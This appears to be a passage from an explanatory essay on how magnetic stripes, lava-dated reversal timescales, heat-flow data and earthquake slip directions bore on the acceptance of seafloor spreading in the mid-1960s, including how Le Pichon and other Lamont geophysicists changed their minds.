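| 0.90–0.95 | Jaramillo | 40.5–42.8 | 9–9.5 |
| 1.80–1.95 | Olduvai | 81–87.8 | 18–19.5 |
| 2.40–3.00 | Gauss, after the Mammoth event | 108–135 | 24–30 |
| 3.20–3.40 | Gauss, before the Mammoth event | 144–153 | 32–34 |
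| 8.84–10.00 | not yet dated on land | 398–450 | 88–100 |

Only the first five rows compare the sea floor with dated lavas, and at the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge they end 153 km from the axis. Beyond that, Pitman and Heirtzler chose the blocks to reproduce the anomalies, so a good fit was guaranteed.

The Jaramillo event lasts only 50,000 years in their list, less than half the 120,000 years implied by the lava dates. Both figures were rough, because a stripe 2 km wide is close to the limit of what a magnetometer at the surface can detect, and the error in each lava date was about as long as the event. Swetnam reports later dating that puts the event between about 1.00 and 1.07 million years ago. That duration of about 70,000 years is closer to the sea-floor estimate.

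### The same blocks under a slower ridge

Pitman and Heirtzler tested the older part of their list on a ridge they had not used to make it, the Reykjanes Ridge, on the other side of the world. Vine had told them that the last 3.4 million years of reversals fitted there at a spreading rate of about 1 cm a year, so they compressed the whole Pacific model horizontally by a factor of 4.5. They left the blocks 2 km thick and used the water depth and magnetic field of the North Atlantic.

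The calculated profile differed from the Pacific one in shape as well as width. The depth of the water weakens the anomaly much more when a stripe is less than a quarter as wide, so short periods that had produced separate peaks in the Pacific merged or disappeared. The shortest period in the list, from 7.08 to 7.12 million years ago, would produce a stripe 1.8 km wide in the Pacific but only 0.4 km wide at the Reykjanes Ridge.

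Pitman and Heirtzler compared their predicted profile with three profiles from the aerial survey and called the similarity "generally good, especially on the eastern side". But they judged the fit by eye and gave no measure of it. They also selected only three of the 58 courses, though for reasons unrelated to the fit. These courses were among the longest and were the farthest from Iceland, which might have disturbed the anomalies.

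The comparison is most informative between 34 and 100 km from the axis. On this model, the rocks there are 3.4 to 10 million years old, too old for the lava timescale to have helped determine the pattern. Pitman and Heirtzler took the spreading rate from the younger rocks nearer the axis, and the order and relative widths of the stripes from the South Pacific, so they could adjust only the strength of the magnetization.

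Pitman and Heirtzler concluded that both ridges had spread at constant rates for 10 million years. The match could not prove this, because the patterns would also have agreed if both rates had changed at the same time and in the same proportion, though the dates in the list would then have been wrong. They thought constant rates were the more reasonable explanation. They did allow the rate to vary along a ridge, because the spacing of the anomalies varied somewhat among their four profiles and anomaly 3 was locally compressed on one of them. This made a local misfit easier to excuse, although such variation cannot change the order of the stripes.

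Spreading rates turned out to be only approximately constant. Malinverno recounts that Heirtzler, Pitman and their colleagues used the South Atlantic to extend the method to about 80 million years in 1968, and warned about the same assumption of a constant rate. Later radiometric dates showed that the South Atlantic's rate had varied too. However, an analysis cited by Malinverno found that large plates take at least a million years to change speed by 10 to 20 per cent, which supports Vine's belief that sudden jumps were implausible.

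A similar comparison soon followed in the central Atlantic. *Magnetic Anomalies over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge near 27°N* (1967) reports ten profiles whose anomalies are parallel to the ridge and symmetrical about it, and interprets them with the timescale from the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge. Vacquier had found no such bands at the ridges in 1965, so the profiles were useful evidence that the Reykjanes Ridge was not a special case.

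### One timescale for several ridges

Vine's paper appeared two weeks after Pitman and Heirtzler's and compared more ridges. He used the lava timescale for the last 4 million years and chose a spreading rate for each ridge to fit the width of its central anomaly. The positions of the other stripes then followed from the dates. He called the agreement between the calculated and measured profiles remarkably good.

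| Ridge | Rate on each side (cm a year) | Rate of separation (cm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjanes Ridge | 1, or slightly less | 2 |
| Carlsberg Ridge | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mid-Atlantic Ridge, South Atlantic | 1.5 | 3 |
| Juan de Fuca Ridge | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Pacific–Antarctic Ridge | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The figures of 4.4 and 4.5 cm a year for the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge are not independent, because Vine used the same Eltanin-19 profile as Pitman and Heirtzler. Both papers give the speed of one side. Some later accounts mistake it for the speed at which the two plates separate, which is twice as high. If 4.5 cm a year were the total, each side would move at 2.25 cm a year, and the boundary 31.5 km from the ridge axis would be 1.4 million years old instead of 0.7 million.

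Vine also checked the rate at the Reykjanes Ridge without using magnetism. The ocean there is about 1,200 km wide if Rockall Bank, a shallow area west of Scotland, is a fragment of continent. The oldest volcanic rocks in western Scotland and eastern Greenland are about 60 million years old. If they erupted when the land began to split, each side has moved 600 km in 60 million years, or 1 cm a year. Vine described the magnetic rates as "in exact agreement" with those that continental drift required. The distances and dates are too rough to justify the word "exact", but the agreement is still evidence, because the calculation could easily have given a rate several times too high or too low.

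Backus predicted that the stripes in the South Atlantic would widen towards the south. Vine noted that the whole group of central anomalies does widen in that direction on published profiles, and thought this might be the effect Backus had described. He did not calculate the expected widening, so this was only an encouraging sign.

The Red Sea was a harder case because its floor is narrow and probably includes pieces of continent. Vine ended his model at the edges of the central trough and used a spreading rate of 1 cm a year on two crossings. The predicted curves only roughly matched the measurements, as he had expected for such a young ocean.

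### Matching irregularities 11,000 km apart

Vine made a closer comparison that did not require a constant spreading rate. He first inferred the boundaries between normal and reversed rock from the profiles alone, then plotted their distances from the axis against the dates from the lavas. If a ridge has spread at a constant rate and the dates are correct, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the rate.

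The points for the Juan de Fuca and Pacific–Antarctic ridges lay close to straight lines, but they strayed from those lines in the same way at both ridges, which are 11,000 km apart. Either both ridges had sped up and slowed down together, or some of the dates were slightly wrong. The second explanation is much simpler, because one wrong date would displace the points for that reversal on every ridge. Vine therefore proposed small corrections to the lava timescale, though he wanted many more profiles before anyone relied on those corrections.

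The two ridges disagreed only around the Mammoth event. The wider stripes of the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge suggested to Vine that this reversed event was really more than one, with a short normal period inside it. He was now using the stripes to infer reversals, as he could have done a year earlier for the Jaramillo event.

Vine used Eltanin-19, a South Pacific profile, to extend the timescale to 11.5 million years, then looked for the older reversals in the North Pacific. Eltanin-19 has four peaks from normal periods between 4 and 5 million years ago and a broad peak from a normal period between 9 and 10 million years ago. He identified all of them on the *Pioneer* map, which Raff and Mason had published five years earlier. He then assembled a long profile north-west of the Juan de Fuca Ridge, allowing for places where faults had shifted the bands, and found that it closely resembled Eltanin-19.

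The predicted peaks were in the same order as the measured ones, but a constant spreading rate could not reproduce their spacing. At the Juan de Fuca Ridge, a rate of 2.9 cm a year fit the last 5.5 million years, but the width of the older stripes required 4 or 5 cm a year. The profiles could not show whether this ridge had slowed down or the southern one had sped up. Vine favoured a slowdown in the north, where he thought North America was interfering with the ridge. Riddihough (1984) later found from more detailed magnetic maps that spreading in the Juan de Fuca region had generally slowed over the last 10 million years, while the ridge turned clockwise.

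### The flanks and the missing central anomalies

Vine's third difficulty, the stronger anomalies on the flanks, was harder to resolve. He explained them by proposing that reversals had become more frequent about 25 million years ago. This could be tested, because the change should occur at the same age everywhere and so lie farther from the axis at faster-spreading ridges, about 375 km away at 1.5 cm a year and 1,125 km at 4.5 cm a year.

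Vine reported that a preliminary look at many profiles supported a change at about that age. He added that the field seemed to have kept one polarity throughout the Permian, so the frequency of reversals could clearly vary. But no lava timescale went back 25 million years, and he had to assume that the ridges had spread at their present rates for all that time.

The flank anomalies did match between distant places. George Peter had traced one group for 2,800 km down the north-east Pacific, and two other researchers had found a group on neighbouring tracks south of New Zealand. Vine suggested that the two groups were the same sequence, formed at spreading rates in the ratio 3 to 2. He used that ratio, and a rate of 4.5 cm a year for the north, to sketch a history of the Pacific floor back to the late Cretaceous. He stressed that this history was speculative until someone had used it to predict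 anomalies in other oceans.

Vine also examined about 100 crossings of the worldwide ridge system for a central anomaly of the right shape and sign, which every ridge that had spread in the last million years should have. He found good agreement except in two areas, the Labrador Sea and the ridge south-east of South Africa. The Lamont geophysicist Manik Talwani pointed out a possible third in the Arctic. Vine concluded that the first two ridges were no longer spreading. Seismic soundings supported this for the Labrador Sea, where they had revealed an extinct ridge buried under sediment. For the ridge near South Africa, he could point only to unusual depths and to faults that might account for its earthquakes. He was wrong about that ridge, which is active but spreads very slowly.

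## Which features made the pattern so hard to explain away?

Geophysicists had judged most of these fits by eye, and a determined fixist could have found an excuse for any single profile. It was much harder to find an explanation other than spreading for seven features together:

- The bands are symmetrical about a line that topography and earthquakes had already marked.
- They continue for hundreds or thousands of kilometres.
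- Their widths form an irregular sequence.
- The sequence agrees with one that other people had dated on land by other methods.
- Each ridge needs only one adjustable number, its spreading rate.
- The same sequence appears in several oceans.
- The rates are about as high as continental drift requires.

These features are not equally strong evidence, and some of them also fit explanations that don't involve spreading.

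### Symmetry about a known line

Anyone can find some symmetry in a long, irregular curve if they are free to choose its midpoint, so the symmetry of a magnetic profile is better evidence when something other than magnetism has located the axis. Pitman and Heirtzler plotted the depth of the sea floor beneath each of their magnetic profiles, and their map showed the earthquakes recorded in the region between June 1954 and May 1965. Wilson inferred the position of the Juan de Fuca Ridge's axis from faults and earthquakes before he looked at the magnetic map. The symmetry of the Explorer Ridge is weaker evidence because Vine found that ridge by colouring the magnetic bands, though he could also point to a pronounced ridge in the sea floor at the same place.

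The symmetry of the bands is evidence against any cause unrelated to the ridge. If the bands were ancient structures in a permanent floor, there would be no reason for the sequence on one side to reappear in reverse order on the other. But a floor can be symmetrical without spreading. The stretching that Ewing proposed, for example, might break the crust into similar blocks on both sides. Heirtzler and colleagues had this kind of cause in mind for the Reykjanes Ridge.

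The fine detail of Eltanin-19 is much harder to explain this way. Blocks on opposite sides of the ridge would have had to break at matching distances from the axis repeatedly for 500 km. Even Vine and Wilson, who supported spreading, had thought in 1965 that a high degree of symmetry was improbable, because real ridges are much more complicated than their model.

### Bands that follow the ridge

The Pacific bands keep their shape and spacing for thousands of kilometres. According to Vine, only isolated undersea mountains, volcanic ridges and fracture zones interrupt them. Most processes that concentrate magnetic minerals act locally. A volcano can strongly magnetize a patch of sea floor, but a row of volcanoes would produce a row of patches rather than a straight-edged band.

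The bands also follow the ridge when it changes direction, as the numbered anomalies do near 47° south on the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge. The bands are therefore unlikely to be an effect of the ships' courses or of the present magnetic field, since neither would be expected to follow a bend in the ridge.

The bands' continuity is weaker evidence against faulting, because faults can also be very long and straight. But over much of the north-east Pacific, neither the sea-floor relief nor the available seismic soundings showed blocks that matched the bands.

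### An irregular sequence already dated on land

Pitman and Heirtzler list nine intervals over the last 3.4 million years. From most recent to oldest, they lasted 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.85, 0.15, 0.45, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 million years. The longest is 17 times as long as the shortest. Folds, cracks or faults might easily produce evenly spaced stripes, but there is no reason they would produce this sequence.

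If the rate is steady, dividing a boundary's distance from the axis, *d*, by the distance *d*₁ of the youngest boundary removes the speed and leaves the ratio of their ages, *t* and *t*₁:

*d*/*d*₁ = *t*/*t*₁

Given the dates in the list, the other eight boundaries should lie 1.29, 1.36, 2.57, 2.79, 3.43, 4.29, 4.57 and 4.86 times as far from the ridge axis as the youngest one. These ratios should be the same on every steadily spreading ridge. At the Juan de Fuca Ridge, the central stripe ends about 20 km from the axis, so the Jaramillo stripe should lie between 25.7 and 27.1 km. In Vine's model, it lies at about 27 km.

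The people who produced the land dates were not trying to explain the sea floor, and they mostly used measurements of potassium, argon and the magnetism of lava. Mason and Raff published their Pacific map in 1961, two years before the first lava timescale, so neither group could have adjusted its results to suit the other's. Pitman and Heirtzler later used the spacing of the anomalies to adjust some details of their list, such as the length of the Jaramillo event, but the main dates came from lava.

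The historian Henry Frankel considered this agreement decisive. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, he argued that three very different methods, using lavas, deep-sea cores and magnetic stripes, had produced the same reversal timescale, and that fixists could not explain the coincidence. His argument slightly overstates the case, because the cores took their dates from the lavas.

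### One adjustable rate for each ridge

Vine emphasized that the spreading rate was the only number his model added to the lava timescale, apart from properties of the magnetized layer that hardly affect where the stripes begin and end.

Five ridges with nine stripe boundaries on each side have 90 boundary positions. The lava dates and five spreading rates predict all of them, although some stripes are too narrow to see at slow ridges. Someone who attributes the stripes to different kinds of rock has to choose each position separately. Mason and Raff could choose the positions of their slabs this way, so their close fit to the Pacific profiles was weak evidence.

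In practice, the spreading model was more flexible than this count suggests. Pitman and Heirtzler sketched four ways in which differences along a ridge could disturb the pattern:

- If the rate changes slightly along the ridge, bands far from the axis remain parallel to each other but not to the ridge.
- If it changes a lot, even the bands near the axis are no longer parallel to the ridge.
- If the rates differ on the two sides of a fracture zone, the offset is larger for older bands.
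- If two neighbouring pieces of ridge are not parallel, the floor between them has a disturbed pattern.

They thought large changes in the spreading rate might explain the bands east of the Gorda Ridge. All four sketches are physically reasonable, but a supporter could use them to excuse many misfits. A second rate had also been needed to explain the older stripes at the Juan de Fuca Ridge. The best evidence therefore comes from profiles that a single rate could explain, such as Eltanin-19 over the last 3.4 million years.

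### The same sequence in other oceans

In 1965 Vine and Wilson compared a profile across the Juan de Fuca Ridge with the only one available from the East Pacific Rise. Vine later called this a "rather rash comparison", but he thought the four new *Eltanin* profiles had vindicated it. Pitman and Heirtzler also saw a striking resemblance between the central anomalies at the two ridges. They reported that profiles from the South Atlantic and from the ridge south of Australia looked suitable for the same model, though they had not yet worked out the details.

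*Magnetic Anomalies over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge near 27°N* presented ten profiles in 1967. By March 1968, according to Malinverno, researchers at Lamont had found the same symmetrical pattern in the Indian, Pacific and South Atlantic oceans, more than 1,000 km from the ridge axis.

The same pattern appeared at different ridges, which is strong evidence against local causes. A particular history of faulting or volcanic activity might explain the bands at one ridge, but other ridges would have needed the same history, stretched or compressed by a constant factor. A worldwide cause is far more plausible, and reversals of the Earth's magnetic field were the only known worldwide events with the right sequence of dates.

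### Rates of the right size

Vine compared the spreading rates with the ages of the oceans. Drift should have begun with molten rock intruding into the edges of the separating continents and the sea flooding them. From traces of these events, he estimated that the main part of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge was 150 to 200 million years old and the ridge in the north-west Indian Ocean 80 to 100 million years old. He judged these ages compatible with a rate of 1.5 cm a year on each side, which would have added 2,250 to 3,000 km of new floor to each side of the Atlantic ridge and 1,200 to 1,500 km to each side of the Indian Ocean ridge.

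This is the weakest of the seven features, because a rate could be badly wrong and still seem plausible. In 1965 Vine and Wilson thought that 1.5 cm a year at the Juan de Fuca Ridge agreed well with movement on the San Andreas fault, but a year later Vine nearly doubled the rate. In the South Pacific the two sides of the ridge were separating at almost 9 cm a year, whereas people usually quoted 1 or 2 cm. Some rates could still be ruled out. A hundredth of a centimetre a year would have been far too slow to open the Atlantic in 200 million years, and a metre a year would have opened it in less than 10 million.

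### How the rival explanations compare

Four other causes could produce magnetic contrasts in rock. The table compares them on the assumption that the sea floor does not spread:

| Possible cause | Symmetry about the ridge | Long, continuous bands | The sequence dated on land | The same sequence at other ridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different types of rock | possible if the ridge formed in matching blocks | possible, but needs very regular blocks | no reason to expect it | no reason to expect it |
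| Relief of the sea floor | roughly, because many ridges are symmetrical | possible near ridges, but not over flat floor | no reason to expect it | no reason to expect it |
| Changes in the strength of the field | not by itself | not by itself | not by itself | not by itself |
| Minerals that reverse their own magnetism | possible if the minerals alternate in matching blocks | possible, but needs very regular blocks | no reason to expect it | no reason to expect it |

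Vine and Matthews had conceded an alternative in which strongly magnetic blocks lay next to weak ones. A better version would have the floor spreading while the lava at the ridge alternated between strongly and weakly magnetic. This would make the bands symmetrical and continuous, and it could fit one ridge perfectly. But the lava would have had to change at every ridge at the same times, and those times would have had to match the reversals recorded in lavas on land. Because this version includes spreading, it would not have helped a fixist.

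Relief had to be taken seriously as an explanation because mountains and valleys on many ridges run parallel to the axis. But the test on the Carlsberg Ridge had shown that relief with uniform magnetization gives the wrong profile, although it explains some individual peaks. Relief also adds irregularities to profiles that otherwise match the spreading model, so small misfits are not surprising.

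A change in the strength of the Earth's field affects the whole globe at once. It can produce bands only if strips of the sea floor become magnetized at different times, in order of their distance from the ridge, as they do in spreading. A field that grew stronger and weaker without reversing could therefore explain the bands without reversals, but not without spreading. Reversed lavas on land counted against a field that never reversed, and Vine thought that changes in strength might have occurred alongside reversals.

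For self-reversal to produce the stripes, ordinary and self-reversing minerals would have to alternate across the sea floor. Verhoogen's slow process would not produce this alternation. If all the basalt reversed itself after, say, 700,000 years, everything older would be magnetized opposite to the field in which it cooled. A constant field would then leave only one boundary on each side of the ridge. The agreement between lavas of the same age on different continents had already counted against self-reversal. The stripes added to that evidence by showing the same sequence in rock from entirely different places.

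### How improbable is a chance match?

A simple calculation shows why several matching boundaries are much stronger evidence than one. It uses probabilities assumed for illustration, because nobody had measured how often a rival cause would produce the same pattern.

The lava timescale has nine boundaries in the last 3.4 million years. One of them sets the spreading rate, which leaves eight to test. Suppose that, if some rival explanation were true, each of these eight would have a one in five chance of lying close enough to its predicted position to count as a match. If the boundaries were independent, the chance that all eight would match is

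(1/5)⁸ = 1/390,625

or about once in 390,000 trials.

The boundaries are unlikely to be independent, however. The two edges of a narrow block come together, so a block that happens to lie in the right place for the Jaramillo event matches two boundaries at once. If the two edges of the Jaramillo, Olduvai and Mammoth events each count as a single test, only five tests remain and the chance rises to 1 in 3,125. Dependence could also be stronger. Suppose the first boundary matches with a chance of one in five, but each match raises the chance for the next boundary to one in two. The chance of eight matches is then

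(1/5) × (1/2)⁷ = 1/640

If all eight boundaries always matched or failed together, the chance of all eight matching would be one in five, and the last seven would add no evidence beyond the first.

These figures say only how well the rival explains the match. Spreading might also fail to produce a clear match, for instance because of faults or an uneven rate. The likelihood ratio compares the two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

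likelihood ratio = *P*(match if the floor spreads) / *P*(match if the rival is true)

To update the odds between the two hypotheses, multiply the earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose a spreading floor has an even chance of producing eight clear matches, and a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 99 on spreading against the rival:

| Assumption about the eight boundaries | Chance of a full match under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's new odds on spreading |
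|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 1 in 390,625 | about 195,000 | about 1,970 to 1 |
| each short event counts once | 1 in 3,125 | about 1,560 | about 16 to 1 |
| each match raises the next chance to one in two | 1 in 640 | 320 | about 3 to 1 |
| all match or fail together | 1 in 5 | 2.5 | about 1 to 40 |

The result depends heavily on how closely the boundaries are linked. If they are moderately dependent, a single profile would leave this sceptic only somewhat in favour of spreading. A second ridge helps more than extra boundaries on the same profile, because a local cause in the Pacific has no obvious link to one in the North Atlantic. If the probability of a chance match is 1 in 640 at each ridge and the ridges are independent, the probability of a chance match at both is about 1 in 410,000.

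A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival hypothesis is used for comparison. If both hypotheses make an observation equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports a similar idea from the philosopher Nunan, who held in 1984 that a fact is not novel support for a hypothesis if a rival has already used it and can readily explain it.

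### Many magnetizations for one profile

Different arrangements of magnetized rock can produce the same magnetic profile, so even a perfect magnetometer could not tell them apart. Geophysicists were also unsure which rocks carried most of the magnetization. Tivey, who measured the magnetism of crust exposed on a steep undersea slope at the Blanco fracture zone, describes agreement on the source of the stripes as one of the most elusive parts of the Vine–Matthews hypothesis.

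Different arrangements of magnetized rock can produce the same profile, but this weakens the main test less than it might seem to. The test uses lava dates, a spreading rate and an assumed layer to predict a single profile, which measurements can contradict. The objection was stronger against the older part of Pitman and Heirtzler's list, where they chose the blocks of magnetized rock from the profile itself, until a comparison with another ridge tested their choice.

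### Selected profiles and a stronger central block

Pitman and Heirtzler presented Eltanin-19, the clearest of four profiles, as the most striking example of symmetry. Choosing the best profile makes a chance match more likely. If one profile had a 1 in 640 chance of matching by accident, the best of four independent profiles would have a chance of about 1 in 160. But Pitman and Heirtzler published all four, and most of the numbered anomalies appeared on each.

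Vine's selection from the Reykjanes survey was less open to this problem. Of the 58 courses, the first four and last five did not cross the crest. He showed numbers 15, 25, 35 and 45, evenly spaced through the rest. A regular interval leaves much less room for picking the best matches, though it doesn't prove that he never considered other courses.

The double-strength central block was also an adjustment, but the factor of two came from the small survey of the Carlsberg Ridge, and Vine used it for other ridges without fitting a new value to each. It therefore added one assumption for the whole set of profiles, and it could not move a boundary to the right distance from the axis.

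### An expanding Earth

The stripes alone could not rule out Heezen's expanding Earth, because new sea floor forming at the ridges would record reversals in the same symmetrical order. The stripes at a ridge are therefore about as likely under expansion as under Hess's hypothesis (a likelihood ratio close to 1), however well they match the lava dates. Wilson had taken expansion seriously and worked on it alongside contraction and convection in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

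The two hypotheses differ in what happens to old floor. If none of it sinks back into the mantle, the Earth's surface must grow by the area of all the new floor. The timescale of 1968 suggested that roughly half of the ocean floor was less than 80 million years old. Oceans cover about 70 per cent of the Earth, so this young floor makes up about 35 per cent of the surface. Without it, the Earth 80 million years ago would have had only 65 per cent of its present surface area, and its radius would have been √0.65, or about 81 per cent, of today's 6,370 km. The radius would have had to grow by about 1,200 km since then, or 1.5 cm a year. If the Earth's mass had stayed the same, surface gravity 80 million years ago would have been about 50 per cent stronger than it is now.

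The Earth's expansion is physically very hard to explain, but the magnetic profiles do not rule it out. The long bands off California gave one hint that old sea floor disappears, because they have no matching half to the east. If Vine was right that North America had moved over the ridge crest, a large piece of the magnetic record had gone under the continent. To exclude expansion as the main cause, geophysicists still needed evidence from the deep-sea trenches, where Hess had proposed that the old floor sinks.

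## Why did most sceptics change their minds, and was it the stripes that did it?

The trenches were already a problem for seafloor spreading in 1965. If old floor slid under the continents there, as Hess proposed, it should have crumpled the soft, waterlogged mud on top. But Lamont's surveys found flat, undisturbed sediment in some of the trenches. The only faults nearby were on the ocean side, and they came from stretching rather than compression. Le Pichon, who was writing his thesis at Lamont that year, counted this among his reasons for rejecting spreading. He also thought the magnetic anomalies were hard to reconcile with it, and he had calculated how much heat a spreading floor should give off.

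### Three times too much heat

Le Pichon made the calculation with Marcus Langseth, who had taken many heat-flow measurements in the Atlantic. In Hess's model, rock reaches the ridge crest at the temperature of the mantle and cools from the top as it moves away. In a simple modern version of the calculation, floor of age *t* conducts heat to the sea at a rate of

*q* = *kT*/√(π*κt*)

Here *T* is the temperature difference between the mantle and the sea bed, *k* is the rock's thermal conductivity, and *κ* measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through the rock. With typical values for rock (*k* = 3.3 watts per metre per degree, *κ* = 10⁻⁶ square metres per second) and a mantle at 1,500 °C, sea floor 10 million years old should give off about 157 milliwatts per square metre.

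The measurements had the pattern that Hess's model predicted, but the heat flow calculated from the model was three times too high. Ewing's rival model, in which the convection currents stop short of the surface, gave about the right amount. Le Pichon and Langseth concluded that Hess was wrong.

Le Pichon maintains that both the calculation and the measurements were correct. The instruments recorded how temperature rose with depth in the sediment, which gives only the heat that the rock conducts. Seawater also sinks into cracks in the young crust, warms and carries heat out. Nobody in the field had allowed for this, and researchers found the explanation only after 1969.

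Dan McKenzie, a young Cambridge geophysicist then working in California, repeated the calculation a year later and got a good match. He used a mantle temperature of 550 °C, where Le Pichon had used 1,500 °C. The predicted heat flow is proportional to the temperature, so this change alone divides the prediction by 2.7. According to Le Pichon, McKenzie already believed in spreading and preferred adjusting the temperature to accepting an obvious mismatch. Le Pichon's figure was much closer to the truth, although he had used it to reject spreading.

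Drilling and deeper, more detailed seismic surveys began to answer the trench problem in 1970. The plate's upper surface stretches as the plate bends downwards, which explains the faults on the ocean side. Some of the mud goes down with the plate, and some piles up in folds against the landward side of the trench. The flat layers are recent sediment that has not yet reached that side.

In 1966, when most marine geophysicists changed their minds, neither objection had a good answer.

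### Le Pichon changes his mind

Le Pichon left Lamont in late January 1966 to lead a cruise in the South Atlantic. He went straight from there to Strasbourg, where he defended his thesis in April. In it he concluded that there was convection in the mantle but no seafloor spreading. When he got back to Lamont in early May, Pitman showed him Eltanin-19, the symmetrical profile from the South Pacific. That day he told his wife, "The conclusions of my thesis are wrong: Hess is right."

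The heat flow was still wrong by a factor of three. Le Pichon explains his decision by saying that the corrected reversal dates let him match the anomalies from one ridge to the next, and that this now outweighed what spreading left unexplained. Jeffreys had rejected this way of reasoning. He held that no evidence could be conclusive enough to entitle scientists to reject other evidence that conflicted with it, and that they should look for a new idea to reconcile the two. Le Pichon acknowledges that he and his colleagues instead put the conflicting observations aside until someone could explain them.

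Heirtzler, who published the Eltanin-19 profile with Pitman, was not persuaded immediately. Neil Opdyke, who led Lamont's work on sediment cores, recalled that Heirtzler at first called the profile "too perfect" and attributed it to electrical currents in the upper mantle. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* quotes this from Glen's history, along with Opdyke's view that Heirtzler was looking for a way out of the Vine–Matthews hypothesis.

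### Three meetings in twelve months

According to Glen, the profile overwhelmed the audience when Pitman and Heirtzler presented it to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966. Le Pichon says it stunned everybody, though he was not at Lamont that month and must have heard this from colleagues.

Bullard chaired a NASA conference in New York on 11 and 12 November and could not find a single scientist willing to defend fixism. This is good evidence about the specialists in the room, but poor evidence about geologists in general. Some of those who kept quiet may have had doubts.

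Scientists submitted seventy abstracts on seafloor spreading for the union's next spring meeting, in April 1967. Hess chaired a special symposium in a full amphitheatre. Jason Morgan of Princeton was due to talk about trenches but instead presented the geometry of rigid blocks moving over a sphere, using the same kind of rotation that Backus had applied to South America and Africa. Few people followed the talk, and McKenzie, who later worked out the same principles with Robert Parker, had left before it began. The debate at these meetings had shifted from whether the sea floor spreads to how its pieces move.

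The geologist and historian Ursula Marvin dates the change among American scientists to the winter of 1966, with the reaction "in full swing" by the following spring. Many British scientists had changed their minds earlier. Le Pichon recalls that at a Royal Society symposium on continental drift in London in 1964, almost all the British thought the continents moved, because of recent magnetic evidence from rocks on land, while most of the Americans still thought they were fixed. The stripes therefore cannot explain most of the British conversions, but they explain much better why American marine geophysicists changed their minds so quickly.

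A long, clear profile that matched dated magnetic reversals persuaded people at Lamont, where the idea of the stripes had not been enough. Le Pichon read Vine and Matthews's paper when it came out in 1963 and does not remember any serious discussion of it there.

### Earthquakes as a second test

Wilson's transform faults offered a way to test spreading without magnetism or a reversal timescale. Suppose an east–west fault zone interrupts a north–south ridge, with the southern piece of ridge farther east, as happens repeatedly in the equatorial Atlantic. If the fault has torn apart a once-continuous ridge, the floor north of the fault has moved west relative to the floor south of it.

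If the floor spreads from two pieces of ridge that were never joined, it slips along the fault in the opposite direction. Between the two crests, the floor north of the fault moves east, away from the northern crest, while the floor south of it moves west, away from the southern one. Beyond the crests, the floor on both sides of the fault moves the same way, so earthquakes there should be rare.

In 1965, Talwani and other Lamont researchers had also suggested that these faults moved mainly up and down. Each of the three hypotheses therefore predicted a different kind of slip.

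Seismologists can work out how a fault slipped by studying the first wave to reach distant stations. In some directions this wave begins with a push away from the earthquake, and in others with a pull towards it. Two planes at right angles separate the pushes from the pulls. One of them is the fault, but seismologists can't tell which from the pushes and pulls alone.

Lynn Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, applied this method to 17 earthquakes between March 1962 and March 1966. He used records from a new American network of more than 125 standardized stations and from about 45 others. Lamont had one of only two complete collections of the daily seismic records on film. Morford (2016), in *The Plate Tectonics Revolution*, reports Sykes's recollection that researchers used to write to some 20 stations and wait perhaps a year for the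 data.

Sykes read all the records himself. Four stations consistently disagreed with their neighbours, and the network's data centre confirmed that three of them were recording the ground's movement upside down. After he corrected for this, less than 1 per cent of the readings were inconsistent with his solutions, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in many earlier studies.

Ten of the earthquakes were on fracture zones. In all ten, one of the two possible fault planes ran almost parallel to the fracture zone, and the slip along it was mainly horizontal and in the direction Wilson had predicted. Six other earthquakes came mainly from stretching roughly at right angles to the ridge. Two of these were on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge away from fracture zones, and four were on the continuations of the ridge system in East Africa and the Arctic. Nearly all the earthquakes on fracture zones were between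 the ridge crests, as Wilson's hypothesis required.

The ten earthquakes occurred on nine different fracture zones. If the direction of slip on each zone had been random, the probability of nine correct predictions would have been 1 in 512. The older idea of a torn ridge gave the wrong direction every time. But Heezen's expanding Earth would also have passed this test, since new floor would move away from the ridges in the same way.

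Sykes presented his earthquake results in November 1966, and Cox later wrote that they suddenly made it very difficult not to take transform faults seriously. They came after Pitman's Eltanin-19 profile, and Morford lists them among the discoveries that Lamont's scientists made when they went back through their data in response to it. The stripes therefore started the change at Lamont, and the earthquake results then made it much harder to reverse, because a fixist who explained away the magnetism would have needed a separate explanation for the direction of slip.

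### Did Ewing ever accept it?

Maurice Ewing, who had built the laboratory where much of this happened, had opposed spreading throughout. Accounts differ on whether he ever changed his mind. Morford writes that Ewing thought the theory was wrong, and said so clearly, "until the data changed his mind". Le Pichon writes that Ewing still did not accept plate tectonics at the end of his life. Shortly before he died in 1974, Ewing told Le Pichon that each time his ship came back, he was waiting for evidence that would prove the whole model wrong. He thought the ocean could not be that simple.

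Le Pichon's account is better evidence because he reports a conversation he had himself, though he published this version almost forty years later. Morford's sentence comes from an article about an anniversary symposium at Lamont and gives no date or details. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since Ewing might have come to accept that new floor formed at the ridges while still doubting that a few rigid plates could account for the whole Earth.

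Ewing also made it easier for other people to change their minds. He required his ships to collect every type of data each day, including at least one sediment core, a practice people elsewhere ridiculed. All of the data went into a shared store. According to Heezen, scientists at another institution brought their data home and kept it under their desks. When Pitman found the symmetry, his colleagues could check it against profiles from other oceans almost at once.

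### A revolution in Kuhn's sense?

Several of the geologists involved described the change in terms of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, which determines what counts as a problem and as a solution. In a revolution, a new paradigm replaces the old one. The two are partly incommensurable, meaning their supporters have no fully neutral standard for comparing them.

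Wilson said in 1963 that earth science was "ripe for a major scientific revolution", an idea he later said he had got from Kuhn. Cox thought the history fitted Kuhn's pattern surprisingly well. Tanya Atwater, a geophysicist who learned the geometry of plates from McKenzie and Parker, wrote that the random facts in her head suddenly fell into place, "like an explosion inside". Le Pichon changed his mind similarly suddenly one evening in May 1966.

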